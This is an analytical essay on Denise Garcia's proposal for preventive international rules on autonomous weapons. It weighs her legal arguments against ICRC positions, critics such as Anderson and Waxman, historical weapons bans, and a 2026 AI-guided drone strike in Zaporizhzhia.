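# Denise Garcia's preventive security governance for AI weapons

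## What Garcia proposes

Preventive security governance is the idea that states should write international rules for new kinds of weapon before those weapons spread. Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, introduced the term in 2016 and has applied it mainly to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. She wants a treaty that prohibits these weapons in advance.

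Garcia studied older weapons before AI weapons. Her first two books, listed in the Forum on the Arms Trade's profile *Denise Garcia*, were about emerging rules on small arms (2006) and disarmament diplomacy (2012). In a 2015 article, she wrote about what she calls humanitarian security regimes, meaning arms agreements, such as the landmine treaty, whose main purpose is to spare victims.

Garcia also takes part in the politics she studies. She is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and experts that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, as ICRAC (2025) told a UN meeting. From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a body linked to Germany's foreign ministry, and Northeastern University's page *Denise Garcia* records a later appointment to the Global Commission on Responsible AI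 in the Military Domain. Her 2016 article cites ICRAC among the expert groups whose advice she thinks should guide governments. Her biographical note discloses her ICRAC post, but her role there means the group's agreement with her is not independent support.

### The weapons in question

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the traditional guardian of international humanitarian law (IHL, the law governing conduct in armed conflict), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, and the weapon strikes when software matches the readings to a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a military vehicle. The user knows the profile but cannot determine beforehand who or what will fit it, or exactly when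 and where (ICRC, 2026). Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence, and air-defence systems running on simple rule-based software can meet the definition. However, armed forces increasingly want to add machine learning, which makes the effects harder to predict.

A remotely piloted drone may look the same from the ground as an autonomous weapon, but a person chooses its targets. The operator may be on another continent, but still identifies the target and decides to fire. According to ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such operators have the same legal responsibilities as pilots in a cockpit. A software change can turn the drone into an autonomous weapon by letting it select and engage targets by itself.

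Campaigners often add a further test, "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2016), for example, argued for a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without such control over individual attacks. The standard concerns how much a person must understand, decide and be able to stop, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has provisionally settled on different words. Its *Rolling text* (2025) refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and attaches practical measures to it, including limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a way to switch the weapon off in time.

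### The definition of 2016

Garcia (2016), in *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, used preventive security governance to mean codifying "specific or new global norms" derived from existing international law. These norms would clarify what states may expect of each other and what behaviour they have all agreed to on a given issue. The method applies where an issue has no rules or only imprecise ones.

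Codification means putting a norm into an agreed text. Garcia envisions a treaty for autonomous weapons, but for cyber attacks she would also accept a set of rules drafted at the United Nations. Her model is piracy, which was illegal under customary law, the law that grows out of state practice, before any treaty covered it. The phrase "specific or new" covers both making an existing rule more specific and adopting a rule that states have never had, such as a ban on autonomous weapons.

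Garcia would base the norms on law that already binds states, and she looks to five branches of it for material. For example, one proposal she takes up would extend the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force to cyberspace. This approach is attractive presumably because governments find it awkward to reject a rule that follows from one they have already accepted.

The condition that rules be missing or imprecise is easy to meet, since lawyers can find imprecision almost anywhere. More surprisingly, the definition doesn't mention time, so the method isn't limited to weapons that armies have yet to acquire. Garcia applies it to armed drones, which were already in regular use in 2016. The focus on prevention comes from the argument around the definition.

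### The argument, step by step

Garcia does not set that argument out in one place. Pieced together from the article, it runs like this:

1. All states gain when international rules control or prohibit armaments, so international security depends in part on such rules.
2. More cooperation and transparency about new lethal technologies mean more peace and security. Less coordination and no clear rules mean a more insecure world.
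3. Armed drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks lack clear rules. Either no specific rule exists or nobody can be sure how the general ones apply.
4. These technologies let governments carry out warlike acts without the traditional costs, and they make it harder to establish who attacked and who must answer for it. Civilians are exposed as a result.
5. States usually make rules only after harm has supplied the evidence.
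6. They should therefore write the missing rules now, with scientists and campaigners providing knowledge that governments lack.

The first two steps are premises. Garcia places them within the scholarship on security regimes and non-proliferation but does not defend them at length, and in her conclusion she calls the first a "belief". There is a reasonable case for the first. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, the physicist Altmann (2026) restates the security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself but thereby threatens the others, leaving all less secure. Mutual limits offer one way out. But this supports only the weaker premise that states can gain together from limits that everyone keeps. It leaves open whether *all* states gain from a given ban, since a country with a long lead in some weapon may think it is better off keeping that lead.

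### Three technologies, three remedies

Garcia acknowledges that drones, autonomous weapons and cyber attacks raise different legal problems. She groups them because none has precise rules of its own, and because each lets a government use force with less risk and exposure than before. They are also technically connected, since a remotely piloted drone depends on a communications link that an enemy can hack or hijack. The lack of precise rules seems a weak reason for the grouping, because many other subjects lack them too. The reduced risk and exposure are a better reason, since they explain why leaders might resort to all three too readily.

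Garcia's recommendations differ considerably from one weapon to the next. She does not consider drones inherently illegal and accepts that their operators may be fully able to obey international humanitarian law (IHL). She objects to governments using drones to kill selected individuals in countries with which they are not at war, and concludes that people worry more about this tactic than about the technology. She therefore calls for common norms of behaviour. In a blog summary of the article, she extends the call for preventive frameworks to remote-controlled weapons but does not describe what the frameworks would contain.

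Garcia recommends a clear set of UN rules on preventing cyber attacks. She thinks a treaty with a standing emergency-response body would be the most comprehensive solution, but reports that many authors consider one unlikely because the leading cyber powers distrust each other. She also suggests treating cyberspace as a commons, like Antarctica or outer space, that no state may own or militarise. This would be difficult because, as a passage she quotes points out, armed forces by and large use the same networks as everyone else.

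Garcia recommends outright prohibition only for autonomous weapons. She would ban them even if they might one day comply with international humanitarian law, because she thinks they would still violate other parts of international law.

### Where the idea of prevention comes from

Garcia notes that prevention, as a guide for joint action by states, is better developed in environmental protection than in security. Her references lead to the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development made famous. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. For example, a government following the principle can restrict a suspect chemical before chemists have proved that it causes harm.

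Applying the precautionary principle to weapons changes it in two ways. First, environmental precaution deals with uncertainty about facts, such as whether a chemical is poisonous, while Garcia's definition deals with uncertainty about law. Her argument shifts between the two, but she needs both to make her case, because the law can be vague about a harmless weapon and clear about a dangerous one. Second, enforcement is harder. A government can license, inspect and punish a chemical company, but Altmann stresses that there is no authority above states to do the same with their armies, so any limit on weapons has to rest on voluntary agreement, usually with some means of checking compliance.

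Altmann is the other source of the idea. Garcia cites his 2006 book on military nanotechnology and preventive arms control, a method that researchers in Germany had been developing since the 1990s. Analysts first forecast what a new weapon could technically do, then ask how armed forces would probably use it, including in unusual ways. Next, they assess whether it could damage existing treaties or IHL, be used for weapons of mass destruction, cause military instability, speed up an arms race, proliferate, or harm people, the environment or society. If they find even one of these dangers, they work out possible limits and how to verify them.

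Garcia adopts the aim of Altmann's preventive arms control but leaves out most of its procedure. In her article, she makes no technical forecast of her own, offers no plan for verification, and relies on the judgement of AI scientists where Altmann would run an assessment. Her scope is also wider, since Altmann reserves preventive arms control for technologies that armed forces have not yet introduced, which would exclude the armed drones already in use in 2016.

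### How wide a ban?

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the scientists' open letter in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, as Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons*. According to Stop Killer Robots, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the following January. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), they called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". These would include armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, but not cruise missiles or drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

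Garcia reports this call with approval, along with a broader one from the Stop Killer Robots campaign and ICRAC, which wanted a total prohibition on delegating the decision to kill to machines, in defensive systems as well as offensive ones. She presents the two as largely the same argument and shifts between them in her own wording. In one passage she says a ban must focus on "the delegation of authority to kill to machines". She recommends a treaty prohibiting future lethal autonomous technologies, with no exception for defence. In her closing paragraph, however, she returns to the scientists' formula and asks for a prohibition of *offensive* systems outside meaningful human control.

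The Phalanx, a warship's last defence against missiles, shows how much depends on the choice. It is a radar-guided, computer-controlled gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 (Chansoria, 2015). In automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, tracks it and opens fire without anyone approving the shot. It is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, and the ICRC gives ship-based missile defences as its example of such weapons already in service.

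The scientists' wording permits the Phalanx gun. When a critic of the letter brought up the Phalanx, Walsh replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that the signatories had "nothing against defensive weapons". Chansoria observed that Germany's Mantis and Israel's Iron Dome would also be permitted. The exemption may have had a practical motive, since NATO members, Israel, Japan and others had already spent billions on such systems, according to The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*.

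Garcia's treaty against lethal autonomous technologies would probably ban the gun, unless the word "future" exempts weapons already in service or "lethal" exempts a gun that shoots at missiles. She does not settle either point. A ban on delegating the authority to kill, read literally, would let the crew leave the gun on automatic against anti-ship missiles, which have nobody aboard, but not against piloted aircraft.

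The narrow wording has its own defect, because "offensive" and "defensive" describe a weapon's purpose at a given moment. To show that robots can already kill unaided, Walsh's article cites a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas that, in its automatic mode, will shoot people up to four kilometres away. Guarding a border would ordinarily count as defensive, so a ban limited to offensive weapons would seem to leave that gun in place.

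Diplomats in Geneva have since moved away from defining these weapons by purpose. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair of the CCW expert group told delegates in September 2026 that their working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. The definition therefore covers the ship's gun but does not prohibit it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) bases its proposed prohibitions on the target. It would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger or that have people as their target profile, and would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The Phalanx could still shoot at missiles, but the Korean sentry gun would lose its automatic mode. Garcia's formula about the authority to kill is the closest of her three to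 this approach, but she never works out what it would mean for a particular weapon.

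## Whether existing law is enough

Garcia's method applies only where rules are missing or imprecise, so her case for a treaty depends on showing that current law falls short. She wavers on this in her 2016 article. Near the start, she writes that the new technologies have not yet created "a gaping legal hole" and that existing law "may suffice". Fourteen pages later, she concludes that it "is not enough" for autonomous systems or cyber attacks. The statements are consistent if the first is about 2016 and the second is about weapons still to come, but she never makes that distinction. In the pages between, she surveys five branches of international law and finds different problems for different weapons.

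### Five branches of law

Under the law of state responsibility, a state must answer and make reparation for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Garcia expects attribution to become difficult and warns of a "responsibility vacuum". Attribution is a real problem for cyber attacks, because attackers can hide who they are, but it is less of one for autonomous weapons. If a state's soldiers launch such a weapon, the state has acted, whether or not a soldier picked the target. The main difficulty is finding out whose weapon it was.

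The law on the use of force governs when states may resort to force at all. The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Garcia thinks governments stretch self-defence to cover targeted killings by drone. She also asks whether a cyber attack could entitle its victim to respond with military force. She predicts that autonomous weapons will lower the threshold for starting wars. That may well be true, but it isn't a gap in the law, because sending an autonomous weapon into another country is a use of force under the same rule as sending a bomber.

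International humanitarian law is the existing law that applies most directly to autonomous weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (the proportionality rule). It also bans weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Garcia thinks proportionality is "probably unworkable" for autonomous weapons, because it requires subjective judgement in situations that keep changing. She also worries that in cyber attacks, nearly every installation on a shared network could count as a military target.

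International humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, but human rights law applies in both peace and war. Human rights law protects everyone from arbitrary killing, and states may not suspend that protection even in an emergency. Garcia uses it mainly to argue against targeted killings by drone, but she also expects police forces to use autonomous weapons. The human rights rules on killing are fairly clear. If they prohibit autonomous weapons, they do so already, and a treaty would only make the prohibition explicit.

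Garcia proposes treating cyberspace like Antarctica or outer space, under rules she calls the law of the commons. In her account, states manage such areas jointly, share the benefits and preserve them for later generations. She applies this branch of law only to cyberspace. Its support for a ban on military use there is uncertain, because she also counts the high seas as a commons, and navies lawfully sail them.

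### The Martens Clause and weapons reviews

Garcia also considers two general rules that might cover a weapon no treaty mentions. One is the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions. Under it, people caught up in war remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience until states adopt a fuller code. Garcia infers that a weapon can offend the public conscience without violating any specific rule, and that states must weigh the moral consequences of new technology. Elsewhere in the article she uses the name "Martens Clause" for the bans on unnecessary suffering and superfluous injury, which are separate rules.

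Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause can do by itself. At a minimum, it bars governments from arguing that anything not forbidden by treaty is allowed. Some think it can also make a weapon unlawful on grounds of conscience alone. Garcia would need this stronger reading to show that the clause already prohibits autonomous weapons, but the case she cites gives it limited support. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed the clause but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance. If the clause did not settle the matter for nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how it could for a drone that attacks tanks. It works better as a reason to write a new rule, which is mostly how Garcia uses it.

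The other general rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Garcia finds these reviews insufficient because only a handful of states conduct them regularly and because of the secrecy around them, citing the drone programme as an example. She adds that the framework covers only armed conflict. The treaty's wording partly contradicts this, since reviewers must consider any rule of international law that binds their state, which can include human rights treaties.

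Secrecy is a better argument for a new treaty than poor compliance, because a government that neglects its weapons reviews might neglect a ban too. The state that wants the weapon also reviews it, and outsiders cannot check the result. The reviews also have a technical weakness, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes. If a system is opaque, reviewers may be unable to understand, predict or explain its output. If it goes on learning after activation, the weapon in the field is no longer the one they tested. The ICRC considers weapons that nobody can predict or explain already unlawful, because using them amounts to firing without knowing what they will hit.

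### Beyond the law of war

Garcia's boldest claim is that an autonomous weapon able to comply with IHL would still violate other international law. If she is right, the long dispute over whether machines can tell soldiers from civilians matters much less. The claim needs three premises:

1. Some other body of law applies to the same use of the weapon.
2. That law demands something that IHL does not.
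3. No autonomous weapon can meet the demand, however well it performs.

Human rights law applies in armed conflict, but it requires little that IHL does not. Garcia cites the International Court's 1996 opinion to show that human rights law continues in war. In the same paragraph of that opinion, the Court holds that the law of armed conflict determines whether a killing in war is arbitrary. A strike on an enemy soldier that complies with IHL therefore does not ordinarily violate the soldier's right to life, and Garcia accepts that combatants are lawful targets during hostilities. The law on the use of force adds something, since a strike can comply with IHL and still be part of a war of aggression, but such a war is illegal whatever weapons the aggressor uses. The remaining arguments, from the Martens Clause and human dignity, do not supply a settled rule that every autonomous weapon would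 break.

Her claim is much stronger for policing. Outside armed conflict, officials may use lethal force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. An officer has to judge whether a particular person is an immediate threat to life and whether a warning or an arrest would be enough. A weapon that fires at whoever matches a stored profile does not make that judgement. The ICRC told governments in August 2026 that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons in law enforcement would "likely be incompatible" with human rights law. Human Rights Watch also found that these weapons conflict with the right to life in its 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights*.

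This supports a ban on police use, but it gives armies little reason to abandon the weapons. Artillery is legal in war although it would be illegal in almost any police operation, and nobody concludes that armies must abandon it. To extend the argument to armies, Garcia needs the further premise that weapons built for war will end up with the police. She predicts that most future arms will be used in peacetime, and the ICRC shares her concern, but this is a forecast about how weapons spread.

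### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Garcia asks who would answer for an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon: the manufacturer, the programmers, the commanders or the subordinates who launched it. She tends to treat state responsibility and individual guilt as one problem. A recent case shows why the two should be kept separate.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in the New York Times on 24 August, Kramer (2026) reported that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, onboard AI chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall before reaching them.

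The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong but comes from one side of the war. According to the summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers, and unencrypted code on one showed what kinds of object it was trained to attack. Times reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

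The drone is probably an autonomous weapon, though a borderline case. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only lock on to a target someone has already picked, as earlier drones did when they used AI in the last stage of flight. With this drone, a person picked the gas station and software picked the object within it.

Russia is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. A state is normally responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if software made the final choice of target. It is unclear, however, whether the strike broke a rule. A gas station is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks to test its autonomous drones. If they are right, Russia violated IHL and owes reparation. Reparation would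 be hard to enforce, but that is equally true for strikes by Russia's piloted drones and missiles.

Criminal guilt is personal and usually requires intent or knowledge. The ICRC stresses that a human always makes the decision to launch. If the operators knowingly sent the drone to a gas station that served only civilians, they intended to attack a civilian object. In that case, a prosecutor could charge them, or a commander who gave the order, whatever the software did afterwards. The deaths seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, which could also happen to a drone flying to fixed coordinates. So the strike is a weaker example of an accountability gap than it first appears.

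The gap is clearer if we suppose the operators had sent the drone to hunt army trucks in an area they believed empty of civilians, and it had hit a school bus. Nobody would have intended that. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would probably have to show that someone knew the software was likely to make such mistakes, or at least consciously took the risk, and it is disputed whether taking a risk is enough. Human pilots who make honest mistakes commit no war crime either, so autonomous weapons did not create this gap. But they probably widen it, because more errors will come from software and fewer from people whose state of mind a court can examine. In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that responsibility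 for errors is becoming harder to establish.

The programmers are harder to hold responsible than the commander. Whoever trained the drone to recognise propane tanks may have known nothing about this gas station. They could be accomplices if they knew the army meant to hit civilian tanks, which is possible but would be hard to prove. Nvidia is further removed. It says it does not sell the module in Russia, and according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it cannot track devices that pass through resellers. Selling a general-purpose part without knowing how the buyer will use it would not normally make a company complicit in a war crime. The drone's Russian manufacturer would have a weaker excuse, since it knew it was building a weapon.

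### The case for relying on existing law

Garcia writes that scholarship is "unanimous" that autonomous weapons would transform war by making it easier to start, simplifying moral decisions and removing humans from the decision to kill. On the next page she cites Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, as saying that existing law is sufficient in principle. The word "unanimous" makes her position sound less contested than it was, although scholars could expect such a transformation and still think existing law is sufficient.

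Anderson and Waxman argue against a ban in a 2013 paper subtitled "Why a ban won't work and how the laws of war can". They expect armed forces to automate one function after another, which leaves no obvious point at which to apply a ban. They argue that governments can instead adapt existing rules through weapons reviews and shared standards. A ban might also lead to more deaths, they say, because machines that do not panic or seek revenge could become better than soldiers at sparing civilians. They also warn against judging every weapon by whether an individual can be criminally punished for its use, since states can also be held responsible for violations.

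Kramer reports a newer version of the argument about sparing civilians, in which some experts would *require* AI in future weapons because an ordinary artillery shell cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that can recognise a bus may well be safer than a shell, but it is less clear whether it is safer than a piloted drone. Accuracy also does not protect civilians if an army trains the drone to look for their propane tanks.

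Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, takes a position in between. In a 2014 article he says autonomous weapons have real advantages, such as feeling no fear or hatred, but he treats whether they can comply with international humanitarian law as an open technical question. Proportionality is especially hard because the machine would need constantly updated information about military plans to weigh civilian harm against them. Garcia cites Sassòli when she says that states can still strengthen rules that already apply. That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than saying current law is not enough.

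In *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Garcia (2024) has since shifted to arguments that depend less on how well the technology performs. She argues that military algorithms dehumanise people by reducing them to data, and she calls the instructions for targeting and killing them "immoral codes". She also argues that the mechanisms of IHL were developed to regulate hardware and cannot withstand the challenges of software. She wants updated rules that prohibit killing outside human oversight.

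The argument about hardware is only half convincing. The duties to distinguish civilians and limit harm to them apply to every kind of attack, and Garcia herself wrote in 2016 that under IHL a weapon's effects matter more than its nature. Her argument applies much better to weapons reviews, because a ministry can test a rifle once, while a software update can turn an approved system into a different weapon. The argument about dehumanisation does answer Anderson and Waxman, because an army that kills people for matching a pattern treats them as data, even if its machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers would. However, this is a moral reason to adopt a new rule, and it does not show that one already binds states.

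### The Red Cross's position

The ICRC probably makes a better legal argument for new rules, based mostly on existing IHL. It argues that because the user cannot know beforehand exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, the commander must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is feasible for a warship, which stays a military target. It is harder for a bus carrying troops, which may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. It is harder still for people, because a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and attacking that soldier would then be illegal.

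The ICRC also identifies a question on which the law is imprecise. Many IHL rules govern "attacks", but lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five, and whether an attack begins at activation or when the weapon finds a target. The ICRC considers each engagement a separate attack that begins at activation, when a human can still assess it. A government that counted the whole mission as one attack might weigh its total civilian harm against its total military gain, and so excuse a strike that would be unlawful by itself. This is a stronger example of imprecision than most of those in Garcia's article, which discusses what counts as an attack largely in relation to cyber operations.

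The ICRC agrees with Garcia that states need a treaty, but it wants a narrower ban. Its legal adviser Laurent Gisel stressed that it is not calling for a prohibition of all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would ban only those that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. In November 2026, Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (*ICRC president*, 2026).

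Some of the rules the ICRC wants would go beyond existing IHL, so it does not claim that all of them are law already. Governments that think the present rules are enough can cite this in their support. The ICRC answers that without clear limits, military practice may erode the protections that IHL already gives.

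## Why the rules should come before the weapons spread

The argument for regulating autonomous weapons early is that weapons are harder to give up once armies have them. A government might accept that there are gaps in the law and still prefer to wait and see what the weapons do in practice. But before an army has a weapon, it gives up only the advantage that planners hope to gain. Ten years later, the army has paid for stockpiles, trained its soldiers to rely on the weapon and perhaps scrapped whatever it replaced. Manufacturers depend on the orders, and rival armies have bought their own.

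*Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) argues that influence over a technology declines once it is cheap and widely available, but adds that states have seldom acted before that point. Trager (2022) writes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that destroying weapons and know-how that states already have may be much harder than keeping them from spreading.

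### The missing evidence

Garcia concedes in her 2016 article that "history works against preventive norm making", because campaigners struggle to show harm that hasn't happened yet. A campaign against a future weapon has only forecasts, whereas the campaign against landmines had hospital records and photographs of people who had lost legs.

Garcia proposes debating the likely harm to people and shifting "the burden of military utility", an idea for which she cites John Borrie's work on nuclear weapons. Normally a weapon's critics must prove that it does unacceptable harm, and few people ask the army to prove that it needs the weapon. If the burden shifted, the army would have to show what the weapon achieves, why nothing less dangerous would do, and why the gain justifies the risk to civilians.

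Requiring armies to prove that a weapon is useful works best for weapons they keep out of habit. Landmine campaigners could cite studies showing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, but those studies drew on decades of use. Nobody has such evidence about a new weapon, so whoever carries the burden of proof will probably lose the argument, and armies that expect to benefit from the weapon have little reason to accept that burden. They also have a serious argument for autonomous weapons, because a drone that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the signal.

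### Bullets, balloons and lasers

Garcia names two weapons that states banned pre-emptively: expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998. States adopted the laser protocol in October 1995, and it entered into force in 1998. No army had used such lasers in combat by then.

Expanding bullets are a bigger problem for Garcia's argument. Britain was making them at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, in the 1890s, and its troops fired them on India's north-west frontier before the Hague conference banned them in 1899. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a better example, because states renounced small exploding projectiles before these had spread widely. The delegates of 1899 treated expanding bullets as closely related to exploding ones. This also supports Garcia, because an early rule, even a narrow one, gives later negotiators something to extend.

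But the same Hague conference also produced two early bans that failed. One was a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. States renewed it in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal, and it did little to restrain bombing from aircraft, according to Watts (2015) in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. The other prohibited projectiles designed solely to spread poison gas, which no one had yet developed. In 1915 Germany released gas from cylinders, which were not projectiles, and soon both sides were firing gas shells.

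### The wider set

In *The AI Military Race*, Garcia adds the cases of nuclear and chemical weapons, conventional arms, the oceans, outer space and the ozone layer. Allison Pytlak's *Book Review* in Global Policy reports that Garcia thinks these cases share precaution, ways to reduce distrust, a role for scientists, and "spheres of peace". Antarctica, which Garcia discussed in 2016, belongs in the same group. The cases look less alike when compared by timing, usefulness and visibility.

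| Subject and date of rule | Did the rule come before use? | How useful was what states gave up? | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | Before wide use | Modestly | Yes, from wounds and fragments |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | No | Britain thought very | Yes, from wounds and fragments |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Largely | Slightly, until aircraft arrived | Yes |
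| Chemical weapons, 1899, 1925 and 1993 | Only in 1899 | Moderately | Use, often; stockpiles, with inspections |
| Antarctic bases and weapons tests, 1959 | Largely | Slightly | Yes, through inspections of any station |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes | Slightly, since missiles did the job | Launches, yes; payloads, hardly |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | No | Extremely | Tests and large plants, mostly |
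| Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | No | Very, but substitutes followed | Yes, by sampling the air |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Slightly | Probably, from eye injuries |

A weapon's military usefulness explains more of this record than the timing of its ban. The balloon ban came early and breaches were easy to see, but it collapsed once bombing looked valuable. Watts also thinks effectiveness may matter most, and he suggests that chemical and biological weapons were banned as much for their poor military performance as for the suffering they cause.

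Some of these cases support Garcia less than she suggests. She writes that the Outer Space Treaty rules out installing weapons, but it bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit, not conventional ones. The 1968 nuclear treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning them. The ozone agreement shows that governments can act on scientists' warnings, but it didn't require them to give up a military advantage.

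### Why autonomy may not fit

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the ban on blinding lasers to diplomats as a model for banning killer robots. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor who also wants new rules, replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined her own historical study with Watts's to list twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one of them, public alarm strong enough to sustain a campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

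Blinding lasers met many of the other conditions for a successful ban. States knew exactly what they were giving up, and they could still use other lasers to aim, to dazzle people temporarily, or even to kill them. Autonomous weapons have no comparable substitute where a human could not survive or react in time. They do not necessarily cause a distinctive kind of injury, nobody agrees where the prohibited category begins, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. Crootof compares them to crossbows and submarines, which states tried and failed to ban.

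Watts's study helps explain the comparison. He finds that states are especially reluctant to restrict new ways of reaching the enemy, such as aircraft and submarines, and Crootof describes autonomous weapons as primarily delivery systems. In a follow-up, *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) found that some traits of these weapons make them easier to restrict and others make them harder. He thought states were unlikely to accept a specific rule soon, especially because they were unsure how effective the weapons would be. This is awkward for Garcia, who argues for acting early because of uncertainty.

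Watts does support her on timing, though. He finds undeployed weapons "somewhat tolerant" of prohibition and widely deployed ones resistant, but "by no means prohibition proof". Neither his list nor Crootof's is a precise forecasting tool, because both rest on a small number of cases and several of the conditions overlap.

The landmine campaign argued that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, object to using the same argument against autonomous weapons, because it weakens whenever the software improves. Their paper, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019), recommends arguing from human dignity instead. Sauer is an ally of Garcia's and a fellow member of ICRAC. An article in Just Security makes a similar complaint about the laser ban, whose supporters assumed that medicine could do nothing for the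 blinded.

There is also no physical object to ban. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon and switch on and off, and the victims' wounds look like those from any other bomb or gun. A duty to keep humans in control would therefore suit autonomous weapons better than a list of forbidden devices. Garcia's formula about delegating the authority to kill comes close to such a duty, which may be why these objections weaken it less than they weaken her precedents.

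### Is there an arms race?

Garcia also thinks rivalry leaves little time to set rules. In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, Haner and Garcia (2019) compared the leading developers of autonomous weapons on their efforts to build such weapons, their record in producing advanced automated hardware, and their expertise in AI software. They concluded that the top competitors were the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union.

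They ranked the United States first. Its investment in autonomous weapons rose from $4 billion by 2010 to $18 billion by 2020. China published twice as many AI papers as the United States between 2011 and 2015 and attracted about 60 per cent of world AI funding between 2013 and 2018, but had only a fifth as many leading researchers. Russia wanted 30 per cent of its combat power to be partly or fully autonomous by 2030, but spent only $12.5 million on military AI. South Korea led in sentry guns and had sold one model to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The European Union had the most AI researchers but was divided, with Austria supporting a ban.

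This is a useful picture of 2019, but it is better evidence of capacity than of a race. Papers and researchers are useful to hospitals and search engines as well as armies. South Korea was automating partly because its population growth was slowing, which would still be a reason to automate if every rival disarmed. Ukraine is not on the list, though much of the later development took place there.

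In a 2021 *Nature* commentary, "Stop the emerging AI cold war", Garcia argued that the spread of military AI would make the world less safe and that governments should cooperate instead. She mainly criticized the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt. It had urged rapid development to keep up with China and Russia. According to Northeastern Global News' *Military AI*, Garcia said the commission had "resurrected" the thinking that led to more than 70,000 nuclear weapons.

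The Commission had rejected a ban. It held that well-designed and properly tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, provided a human authorises their use. It also saw no definition that would cover the weapons the United States wanted to restrict without covering systems the country already had. It added that nobody could verify compliance and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. But it wanted the United States, Russia and China to commit to leaving nuclear launch decisions to humans. Garcia's comparison is therefore a little unfair, although the Cold War also produced arms control.

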